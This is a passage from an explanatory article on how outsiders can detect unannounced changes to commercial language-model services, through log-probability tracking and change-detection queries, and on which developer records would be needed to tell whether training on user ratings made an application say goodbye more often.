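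An outsider can at least monitor the base model cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the letter "x" and ask for one word fragment in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. If those probabilities shift much more than they usually fluctuate, something has changed. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year. The team monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that the providers hadn't announced. Of these, 34 affected models with openly available weights, where users might expect more stability. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services, which included the dated GPT-4o version whose results later changed in the 2026 experiment.

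The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also needs probabilities, and only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return them. Changes made with LoRA are the hardest to detect. In one test, 256 steps of full fine-tuning moved the weights about 250 times as far as 256 steps with a LoRA adapter. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model visibly alters the output, then keeps checking those inputs.

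Such monitoring helps narrow down the cause. If the base model and the application change on the same day, a shared update is the most likely explanation. If only the application changes, the outsider can rule out that update and look at the prompt, memory, routing and fine-tuning. Prompts can change suddenly. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update.

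### What only the developer's records could prove

Suppose an outsider has done all this and found that the application says goodbye four times as often as it did in spring, even to new accounts, while the base model hasn't changed. The developer may have trained the application's model on ratings, but employees could also have written friendlier example answers for fine-tuning or added a line about warmth to the system prompt. Nobody can tell from the replies alone which of these happened.

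The developer could settle part of the question with dated copies of the system prompt and the routing rules. Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from files, would show whether the application's weights differ from the base model's. If they do, the training records would show which data the developer used, how much the ratings counted and which model served as the reference. An outsider who doesn't know the reference model can't predict whether the sign-off will stay at 2.7% or rise to 60% over the next five rounds.

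Providers are often unwilling to share even basic information. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't discuss the details. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular reply came from a particular set of weights, but they need the provider's cooperation and don't show how the weights were produced.

To prove that ratings caused the change, the developer would have to run an ablation: train the model again without the ratings, then count the goodbyes in both versions. Meta in effect ran an ablation when it trained a baseline version without the hearts.
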